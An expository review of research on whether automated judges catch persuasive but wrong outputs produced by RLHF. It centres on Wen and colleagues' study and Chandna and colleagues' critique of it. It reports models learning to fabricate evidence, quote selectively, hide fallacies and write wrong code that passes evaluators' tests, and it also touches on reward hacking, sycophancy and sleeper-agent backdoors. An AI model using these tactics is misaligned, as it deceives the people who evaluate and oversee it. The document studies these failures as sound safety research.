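# Can Automated Judges Detect Persuasive but Wrong Outputs Learned Through RLHF?

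## What an automated judge is asked to catch

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it to make models helpful, clear and polite, qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down as rules. But people approve some wrong answers that look right, so a model rewarded for approval can get better at producing them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment in which human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before it.

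Human checking is also slow and expensive, so developers hand much of it to automated judges, meaning any system that assesses an output without a person making the decision. Whether these judges catch the persuasive wrong answers that people miss is an open question.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. For each of many prompts, developers collect two or more responses and ask a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of these comparisons. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another gave Cyril Ramaphosa's name, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but it was longer and more careful in tone as well as more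 accurate, and a single preference label doesn't show which of those qualities led to the choice.

Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

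where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter here, so a high score is not a grade for correctness. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not a correct one. It only has to beat the answer beside it.

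In the last step developers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which it started. The second term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

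Neither formula includes correctness. It has an influence only to the extent that the people who made the comparisons noticed it. A computer can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward correctness directly for those problems. Lambert treats this as a separate kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The problem with RLHF therefore matters most for outputs that nobody can check easily.

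### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that discussions of RLHF easily run together:

- The oracle reward, $R^*$, is what developers really want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit.
- The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the approval of an individual person with limited time.
- The proxy reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that training uses, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

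In the programming task, a program earned $R^*$ if it passed every unit test for the problem (34 tests on average), $R^{\text{human}}$ if a person given ten minutes to check it thought it was correct, and $R^{\text{train}}$ if it passed the two simplest tests.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing better at the intended task. Some of it is easy to spot. In earlier work, one summarisation model learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing barely readable summaries. $R^{\text{train}}$ went up, but any reader would have rejected the summaries. Reward hacking is harder to spot when an output also raises $R^{\text{human}}$ but leaves $R^*$ unchanged, because a developer who spot-checks a few outputs may approve the same wrong answers as the human evaluators.

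The policy never observes $R^{\text{human}}$ during training, but Wen and colleagues hypothesize that it can still learn to exploit $R^{\text{human}}$ because the proxy inherits people's weaknesses. If rhetorical arguments sway the people who supply the preferences, a reward model fitted to those preferences will score rhetoric highly, and the policy will learn to produce rhetoric that sways people.

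A wrong answer that persuades people is more likely to sway an automated judge if the judge has similar weaknesses. There is some reason to expect this. People tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models as evaluators, also lists length among their recurring biases, along with an answer's position in the prompt and a preference for the judge's own outputs. But an automated judge has no ten-minute limit, and it can work through a long passage or a large set of tests without getting tired. Measurements are needed to settle the question.

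### Kinds of automated judge

| Judge | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The prompt and a response | A score |
| LLM judge | Instructions, the prompt and one or more responses | A verdict or score, often with a short explanation |
| Reasoning judge | The same as for an LLM judge | Written reasoning, then a verdict or score |
| Critic | The prompt and a response | Specific flaws, for a person or another judge to weigh |
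| Probe | A model's internal activations | A score or probability |

Reward models differ in what they learn to predict. The Bradley-Terry kind described above predicts human preference, so its target is $R^{\text{human}}$. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect, so its target is much closer to $R^*$. A process reward model learns from labels on each step of a solution.

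An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed how to assess an output. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It tells the model to compare two answers, write a short explanation, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. Accuracy is one of six qualities that it lists, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, so a judge could follow the prompt faithfully and still prefer a wrong answer. Researchers who care about correctness can instead give the same model a single answer and ask only whether it is right. A reasoning judge goes beyond a short explanation and works through the problem in writing before giving a verdict.

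A critic points out possible flaws, and a reader decides whether to accept them. The reader may dismiss a real flaw or believe a false one, so the critic's value depends partly on who reads its output.

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In the simplest method Wen and colleagues describe, researchers record the activations for two contrasting texts and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new output's score is the position of its activations along that direction. Persuasive wording is aimed at readers of the text, but a probe receives the text only through the model's activations.

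### Measuring a judge's errors

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on which outputs are correct. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and a judge accepts 20 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 20 of 50, or 40%. Its false alarm rate, the share of right answers it rejects, is 5 of 50, or 10%. Many papers instead report the complements, which here are a specificity (or true negative rate) of 60% and a sensitivity (or true positive rate) of 90%. The false positive rate is the most important measure for persuasive wrong answers.

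Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two error rates. The judge in the example is right about 75 answers in 100, but that number would change with the mix of correct and incorrect answers even if both error rates stayed fixed. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically under 25% of the invalid feedback, which means a false positive rate above 75%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these errors lowered their overall accuracy only slightly.

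When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, a judge that accepts everything is 92.5% accurate but catches no invalid feedback. A judge that recognises 96% of valid and 25% of invalid feedback is about 91% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%), which makes it roughly 82% accurate. Anyone choosing among these judges by accuracy would therefore pick the one that accepts everything. The study covered ordinary mistakes in one narrow task, used models from 2025 or earlier, and did not measure any effect of RLHF.

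Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. But a judge that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones scores 75%, the same as the judge in the example with a 40% false positive rate. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for choosing judges but advises reading it alongside the separate error rates.

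*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people shows that their results are similar, not that the judge is a reliable instrument. If hurried people accept the same 20 wrong answers and reject the same 5 right ones as the judge in the example, the judge agrees with them perfectly. A better judge that rejected all 20 wrong answers would agree with them less, so it would appear worse. Human labels can serve as gold labels only when they come from people with enough time and expertise to approximate $R^*$.

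A judge's errors also distort the measured quality of the policy. In the example the judge accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so it reports 65% correct when the truth is 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ its specificity and $q_1$ its sensitivity, both estimated from a sample with human labels. Here that gives $(0.65 + 0.6 - 1)/(0.6 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.5$, the true value.

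The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample and the outputs under test. Jain and colleagues, who use a related method, call the stability of these rates across models a strong assumption, and RLHF could plausibly violate it. Suppose that training leaves the policy at 50% correct but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge's false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%. The judge now accepts 75 answers in 100. Applying the correction with the old error rates gives an estimate of 70% correct, so the policy appears to have improved by 20 points when its accuracy has not changed.

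For judges that return a score instead of a verdict, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Anyone using such a judge in practice still has to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers accepted as right, but raises more false alarms by flagging more right answers as wrong.

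### Unintended and intended sophistry

Unintended sophistry, which Wen and colleagues call "U-Sophistry", is skill at making wrong answers convincing that a model picks up from ordinary training, without any developer wanting it. Intended sophistry, their "I-Sophistry", is misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose. They can prompt a model to deceive its readers. They can train it on data that teaches the behaviour, as with "sleeper agents", models trained to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Or they can train it on a reward that they built with flaws for it to exploit.

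An even simpler method is to plant an error in an otherwise sound output, so that researchers know exactly where it is. Experiments with planted errors and intended sophistry are cheap and well controlled, and much of the evidence on automated judges comes from them. Applying that evidence to RLHF assumes that a judge that catches deliberate flaws will also catch learned ones. It might not, because RLHF keeps the errors that the reward fails to penalise, and errors planted by hand haven't been filtered in this way.

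### Four conditions of a direct test

A study would answer the question directly if it met four conditions:

1. The policy learned to produce the outputs in training. Nobody planted the errors or instructed the model to mislead.
2. The training rewarded human approval or a proxy for it.
3. The researchers know which outputs are correct from a source independent of both the judge and the people whose approval shaped the training.
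4. The researchers measure an automated judge on outputs from before and after the training.

The before-and-after comparison matters because a high false positive rate on the trained policy's outputs could simply mean that the questions are hard. Training can also change which questions the policy gets wrong, so Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. Their study meets the first three conditions, but it compared human error rates before and after RLHF, not those of an automated judge.

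If the judge under test also supplied the training reward, the policy has been trained to score well with that judge. The judge's accuracy on other outputs may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on this policy's outputs. Testing a judge that was not used in training gives a cleaner measurement.

None of the studies in the sections below meets all four conditions, so each section states which of them its evidence does meet.

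## The human study that raised the question, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues needed tasks that had known answers but were hard enough for a person in a hurry to get wrong. They chose a reading comprehension task and a programming task.

### How the experiment worked

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and the policy had to solve each in Python.

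Both policies started from models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained both models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments written by humans or GPT-4. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs,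 so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts more strongly ($r = 0.59$) than true correctness did (0.49). For comparison, two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had first used a practice round to drop careless candidates, including people who agreed with whatever the model argued. The readers had three minutes and the full passage. Five thousand tokens is roughly 3,700 words, too many to read carefully in that time, so they had to search for the parts that seemed relevant. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. To keep automated judges such as ChatGPT out of the experiment, the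 researchers did not let the programmers copy the code.

Evaluators did not know which outputs came from the trained policy, and none of them saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and earned more money for correct verdicts. Any rating above 50% counted as approval.

### What happened to the evaluators

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
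|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on abrupt changes in a policy's behaviour, interprets the results for the general reward model as a 1.8-point fall in correctness alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval.

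Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when judging the model trained against the task-specific reward model, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two options. They also judged the initial model poorly, accepting 41% to 47% of its wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per dataset, including 100 that both versions of the model got right and 100 that both got wrong. The false positive rates were calculated from the 100 or so that both got wrong. A rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7, so the rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

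Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the rises either. The programming result is the least secure, since it comes from only ten people and barely reaches the usual threshold of significance ($p = 0.049$). The readers used their full three minutes for both models, while the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so people didn't try less hard. The readers also became more confident in their mistakes, accepting more wrong answers with 100% confidence than before.

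To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded true correctness, then had people judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the human-like rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were mostly unconvincing because the model hadn't been rewarded for persuasion, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Reinforcement learning alone evidently doesn't produce the full effect, which depends heavily on the choice of reward.

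### What the policy learned to do

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The initial model's was often irrelevant or made no sense, while the trained model's was more relevant and coherent. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model picked the wrong option and supported it with a long quotation full of figures about economic benefits. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. One evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree with the answer.

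The trained policy also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The policy wrongly argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines from the story as support. An evaluator wrote that it had provided the evidence needed. Such quotations can mislead even a person who looks them up, because they do appear in the passage.

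Training also changed how the model argued. The initial model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model defended one option throughout. When its reasoning contained a false step, that step tended to be part of a plausible chain of causes and effects, and evaluators missed it.

In programming, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the policy had never seen them. In one case, people accepted a program from the trained policy that passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests and rejected one from the initial model that passed 58.3%.

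The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read as well. They had fewer helper functions and more branching paths, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests, which the policy was good at passing. The programs also contained fewer of the slips that experienced programmers look for. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The initial model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and an evaluator spotted the mistake at once. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't contain that mistake and it passed five tests.

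### The missing stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code may account for much of this. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment is poor evidence of how strongly an ordinary RLHF pipeline produces the behaviour.

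They had set out to extend the work and began by running the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original study, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter on about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

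Chandna and colleagues traced this to truncated stories. During PPO, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical QuALITY passage, although Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86% to 88% of the questions.

If the policy could answer the remaining 12% or so of the questions and had to guess on the rest, its accuracy could rise only from about 52% to about 56%. But accuracy on the reading questions did rise when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, which does not fit easily with this account. If that run used the same shortened stories, either the rise was small or the policy found clues that GPT-4o did not count, perhaps in the wording of the options.

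Both reward models had even less information. They scored the question, the options and the policy's argument without any of the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. That is slightly unfair, since a table in the paper's appendix omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the table also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so few readers would have realized that the reward model received none.

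Together, these facts mean that the reading experiment is close to one in which researchers assign a model the wrong side and ask it to argue. A policy that nearly always answers B picks its letter regardless of the story and then writes the best case it can for that letter, so its wrong answers don't come from misreading. The reward model scores the case without being able to check it.

### The rerun and its limits

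Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup and trained again with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts: the policy now had to reason before answering, and the reward model had instructions to distrust any quotation that an automatic check could not find in the story. Accuracy rose together with reward, from 49% to 72%. (Their account of the training curves gives 36% to 70%, but the direction is the same.)

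In another run they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy no longer fell, but it stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared at this point, because they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while reward rises. Wen and colleagues use a broader definition, which also includes runs where reward rises and accuracy stays flat. This run meets that definition if its reward rose, as it apparently did in all the runs.

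The same run also weakens one of the critique's stronger claims, that the original reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. The text was missing in this run too, yet the fall in accuracy went away, so something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed. The successful run restored the story to both the policy and the reward model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

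A larger gap is that nobody showed the retrained policy's answers to people. The policy is 72% accurate, and the 28% of its answers that are wrong could be more or less convincing than the initial model's wrong answers. The false positive rate depends only on wrong answers, so higher accuracy doesn't show whether it rose or fell. Chandna and colleagues reply that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a reward model can favour both correct answers and persuasive arguments, and a policy trained on it could improve at both.

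*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence that Fluri co-supervised, distinguishes behavioural evidence, which establishes what a model does in a given setting, from functional evidence, which establishes what its behaviour causes. For claims that a model misleads people, the paper argues that functional evidence typically requires tests with people and not only with LLM judges. By that standard, Wen and colleagues have functional evidence, but their pipeline is questionable. The rerun used a better pipeline but produced behavioural evidence instead.

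### The reply

The version of the critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong (2025) includes a response from the original researchers. They say they deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate flawed supervision, but never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the policy to deceive people. They point out that truncation is common in popular training libraries and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They explain that they left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input because real people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer.

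The point about time is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the study had the story and could look up a quotation, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for. The reply also cites earlier debate experiments in which human judges did not have the story, but those judges had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation matched the text.

The two sides also disagree about the label. Chandna and colleagues think the result belongs with intended sophistry, while Wen and colleagues maintain that it was unintended but accept that intention is a matter of degree. Nobody set out to build a misleading model, so "unintended" seems fair. *The Policy Cliff* cites the result as a "real-world demonstration" of its theory, which is too strong for the reading task because the reward model never saw the source text, a defect most developers would want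 to fix. Still, people often rate answers they cannot check, and a reward model trained on their ratings would have a similar problem even without a bug in the code.

The dispute casts less doubt on the programming result. The code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults accounted for most of the programming effect, and they did not retrain a programming policy. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the study's firmest evidence that training on something like human approval makes wrong outputs more convincing. It comes from ten evaluators and a reward the researchers wrote by hand to resemble human checking.

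The dispute mainly affects the second of the four conditions for a direct test, that the training reward stands in for human approval. The rewards in the reading task stood in for the approval of someone who has not seen the story. Neither the original study nor the rerun met the fourth condition, that an automated judge be measured before and after training.

### Which of these tricks a judge could catch

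The reward models were automated judges, and the policy's scores from them rose while its accuracy did not. This is weak evidence about other judges, because these were used to train the policy and were not given the story. The only other automated detector that Wen and colleagues tried was a probe, which did little better than chance. We can only reason about how a better-equipped judge would do, and the answer differs from trick to trick.

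Fabricated quotations are the easiest to catch because a judge with the passage can search it for the quoted words. This requires no understanding of the argument, so rhetoric cannot affect the result. However, the search misses both invented claims without quotation marks and genuine quotations taken out of context, such as the lines about the Belphins.

Catching selective quotation requires reading the rest of the passage. An automated judge has a clear advantage here over a person with three minutes, because it can process all 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question from the full story before asking it whether the shortened stories were sufficient. It chose the right option on 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. A judge could do the same and reject any answer that differs from its own. If the 92% accuracy held on the questions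 that the policy got wrong, such a judge would accept about 8% of the wrong answers, whereas people accepted 65% to 70%.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Questions that the policy gets wrong may be harder than average, and GPT-4o's training data may have included some of QuALITY. GPT-4o also answered without reading the policy's argument. A judge that reads the argument first might be persuaded to choose a wrong answer, so it could matter a good deal whether the judge answers before or after reading it.

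The more consistent arguments and better-hidden fallacies are harder to deal with because they leave fewer clues. A judge that looks for internal contradictions will find fewer in the trained model's arguments, just as people did. It would need to check each step against the passage or work out the answer independently.

In programming, a judge that runs all the APPS tests makes no errors, but only because those tests define correctness in this experiment. A developer who had such tests would use them as the training reward, as Wen and colleagues did in their control. The interesting case is a judge that has the problem and the program but not the tests, and has to read the code or write its own tests.

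Writing more tests helps only if they differ from the ones people write. The program that passed 26.8% of the full tests passed every test its evaluator wrote. It would have had only about a 2% chance of passing three tests drawn at random from the full set, so the kind of test mattered as well as the number. An automated judge can generate large and awkward inputs that a person would not type out, but it also has to know the correct output for each. One way is to write a slow, simple solution to the same problem and compare results, which works if the judge can solve the problem at all. Nearly correct programs would still be difficult to catch, because a program that fails one test in 34 has about an even chance of passing 23 random ones.

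Tangled code made people stop reading and fall back on simple tests. It is unclear whether it would also hinder an automated judge. A language model doesn't tire of following branches, but it too may make more mistakes on complicated code, and the experiment provides no evidence on this.

No published study appears to have run an LLM judge or a critic on these outputs, though the materials for one exist. The trained programming policy is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and the reading policy is there as Wen's *MisleadLM-QA*. Chandna and colleagues were able to download the starting models for both tasks. Without human evaluators, a researcher could generate outputs from each task's starting and trained models, keep the problems that both get wrong, and compare a judge's false positive rates on the two models' outputs.

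A comparison would have to use the same judge and the same treatment of borderline scores for both sets of outputs, and preferably repeat the measurement with several judges. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical model outputs for signs of misalignment, the measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on those two choices. The programming models are the better place to start, because the reading policy was trained on shortened stories with a reward model that had no access to them.

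## Why a judge's test accuracy may not survive optimisation

A judge's false positive rate depends on which wrong answers the policy produces. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of plain wrong answers and 60% of persuasive ones. If 95% of the policy's wrong answers are plain and 5% are persuasive, the false positive rate is

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 12.5\%$$

If training shifts the mix to 20% plain and 80% persuasive, the same sum gives 50%, even though the judge is as good as before at recognising each kind of answer.

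Testing the judge before training gives little warning of this. A test set with 200 wrong answers would contain about 10 persuasive ones, so even if a developer measured the judge's accuracy on those separately, the estimate would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the outputs, and offers a method that allows for different error rates in different regions. To apply it in this example, somebody would first have to sort the wrong answers by how persuasive they are.

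### Why training shifts the mix

The clearest account of the shift comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual RLHF objective, with its price $\tau$ on drift. The policy that maximises it reweights the starting model's responses by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

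Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let $g$ equal 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The frequency of the trait then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{r/\tau}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where the covariance runs over the starting model's responses. Training therefore makes a trait more common exactly when it goes together with high (exponentially weighted) reward in the responses the model already gives. The theorem holds for any trait, so $g$ can just as well mark persuasive wrong answers.

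The shift in the example, from 5% persuasive to 80%, doesn't need extreme optimisation. It multiplies the odds by 76, which takes $\delta/\tau = \ln 76$, or about 4.3, if every persuasive wrong answer scores $\delta$ more than every plain one. Best-of-$n$ sampling, another way to apply a reward model, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On questions that the model always gets wrong, 32 samples are enough to produce the same shift, since the chance that at least one is persuasive is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%.

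Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who supply the preferences. With unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses to a prompt equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. More comparisons from the same people would therefore reproduce their bias more precisely. Because the average depends on how strong each preference is, agreement can win most pairs and still get the lower mean reward. If people prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but prefer correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and correction gets the higher mean reward.

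They tested how often the gap favours agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The same optimisation pressure can therefore make a policy more or less truthful, depending on the prompt. Across the full set, though, a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its starting model.

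The study uses questions with known answers, but the scores came from reward models, not a separate judge, and the responses used to measure the gap were written for that purpose. In its theory, the gap in average reward determines the direction only under weak optimisation, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a blend of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to reward. RLHF pushes the policy towards both. If the feature accompanied good answers in the preference data but doesn't in deployment, RLHF can lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training. The paper gives a two-outcome example of this.

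### Gradual drift or a sudden jump

*The Policy Cliff* makes the stronger claim that a small error in the reward can cause an abrupt change in behaviour when answers tie for the highest reward. For example, if an honest answer and a misleading one both earn a reward of 1, an error of 0.01 in favour of the misleading answer makes it the only optimal choice.

The same paper proves that rewarding randomness in the policy removes the jump. In the example, a randomness bonus with weight 0.1 would give the misleading answer a probability of only 52.5%. The drift penalty in RLHF smooths the policy in a similar way, so for ordinary RLHF the theorem implies only that behaviour can change quickly when the penalty is weak, not that it jumps.

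*The Policy Cliff* also gives empirical evidence, reporting that a slight change to one of three reward models led to widespread differences between two otherwise identical training runs. The paper describes only one run of each kind, and acknowledges elsewhere that runs vary because of noise in the training algorithm. For RLHF, it relies on the disputed study by Wen and colleagues, whose before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a jump from gradual drift even if the result is sound. The paper's proofs don't depend on that study, and neither does the work of Shapira and colleagues.

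### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can push a reward model's score before the score stops being informative. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

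The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

- $R$ is the average gold score, with the starting policy set to 0. The subscript "bon" stands for best-of-$n$ sampling and "RL" for reinforcement learning.
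- $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$ is the distance between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. For best-of-$n$, the quantity under the root is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.
- $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Both come from fitting the data, and they depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Distances are not comparable between the two methods because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

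Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise in the proxy, and the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. A drift penalty worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

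The gold model was trained on human preferences, so its score estimates human approval rather than correctness. The curves therefore show the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$. Gao and colleagues name the remaining gap, between what labellers choose and what they really want, as the main limitation of their work. A wrong answer that fools people could raise both the proxy score and the gold score, so the curves would not reveal the error. In terms of the four conditions, the policies learned their outputs from a stand-in for human approval, but nobody checked those outputs for correctness.

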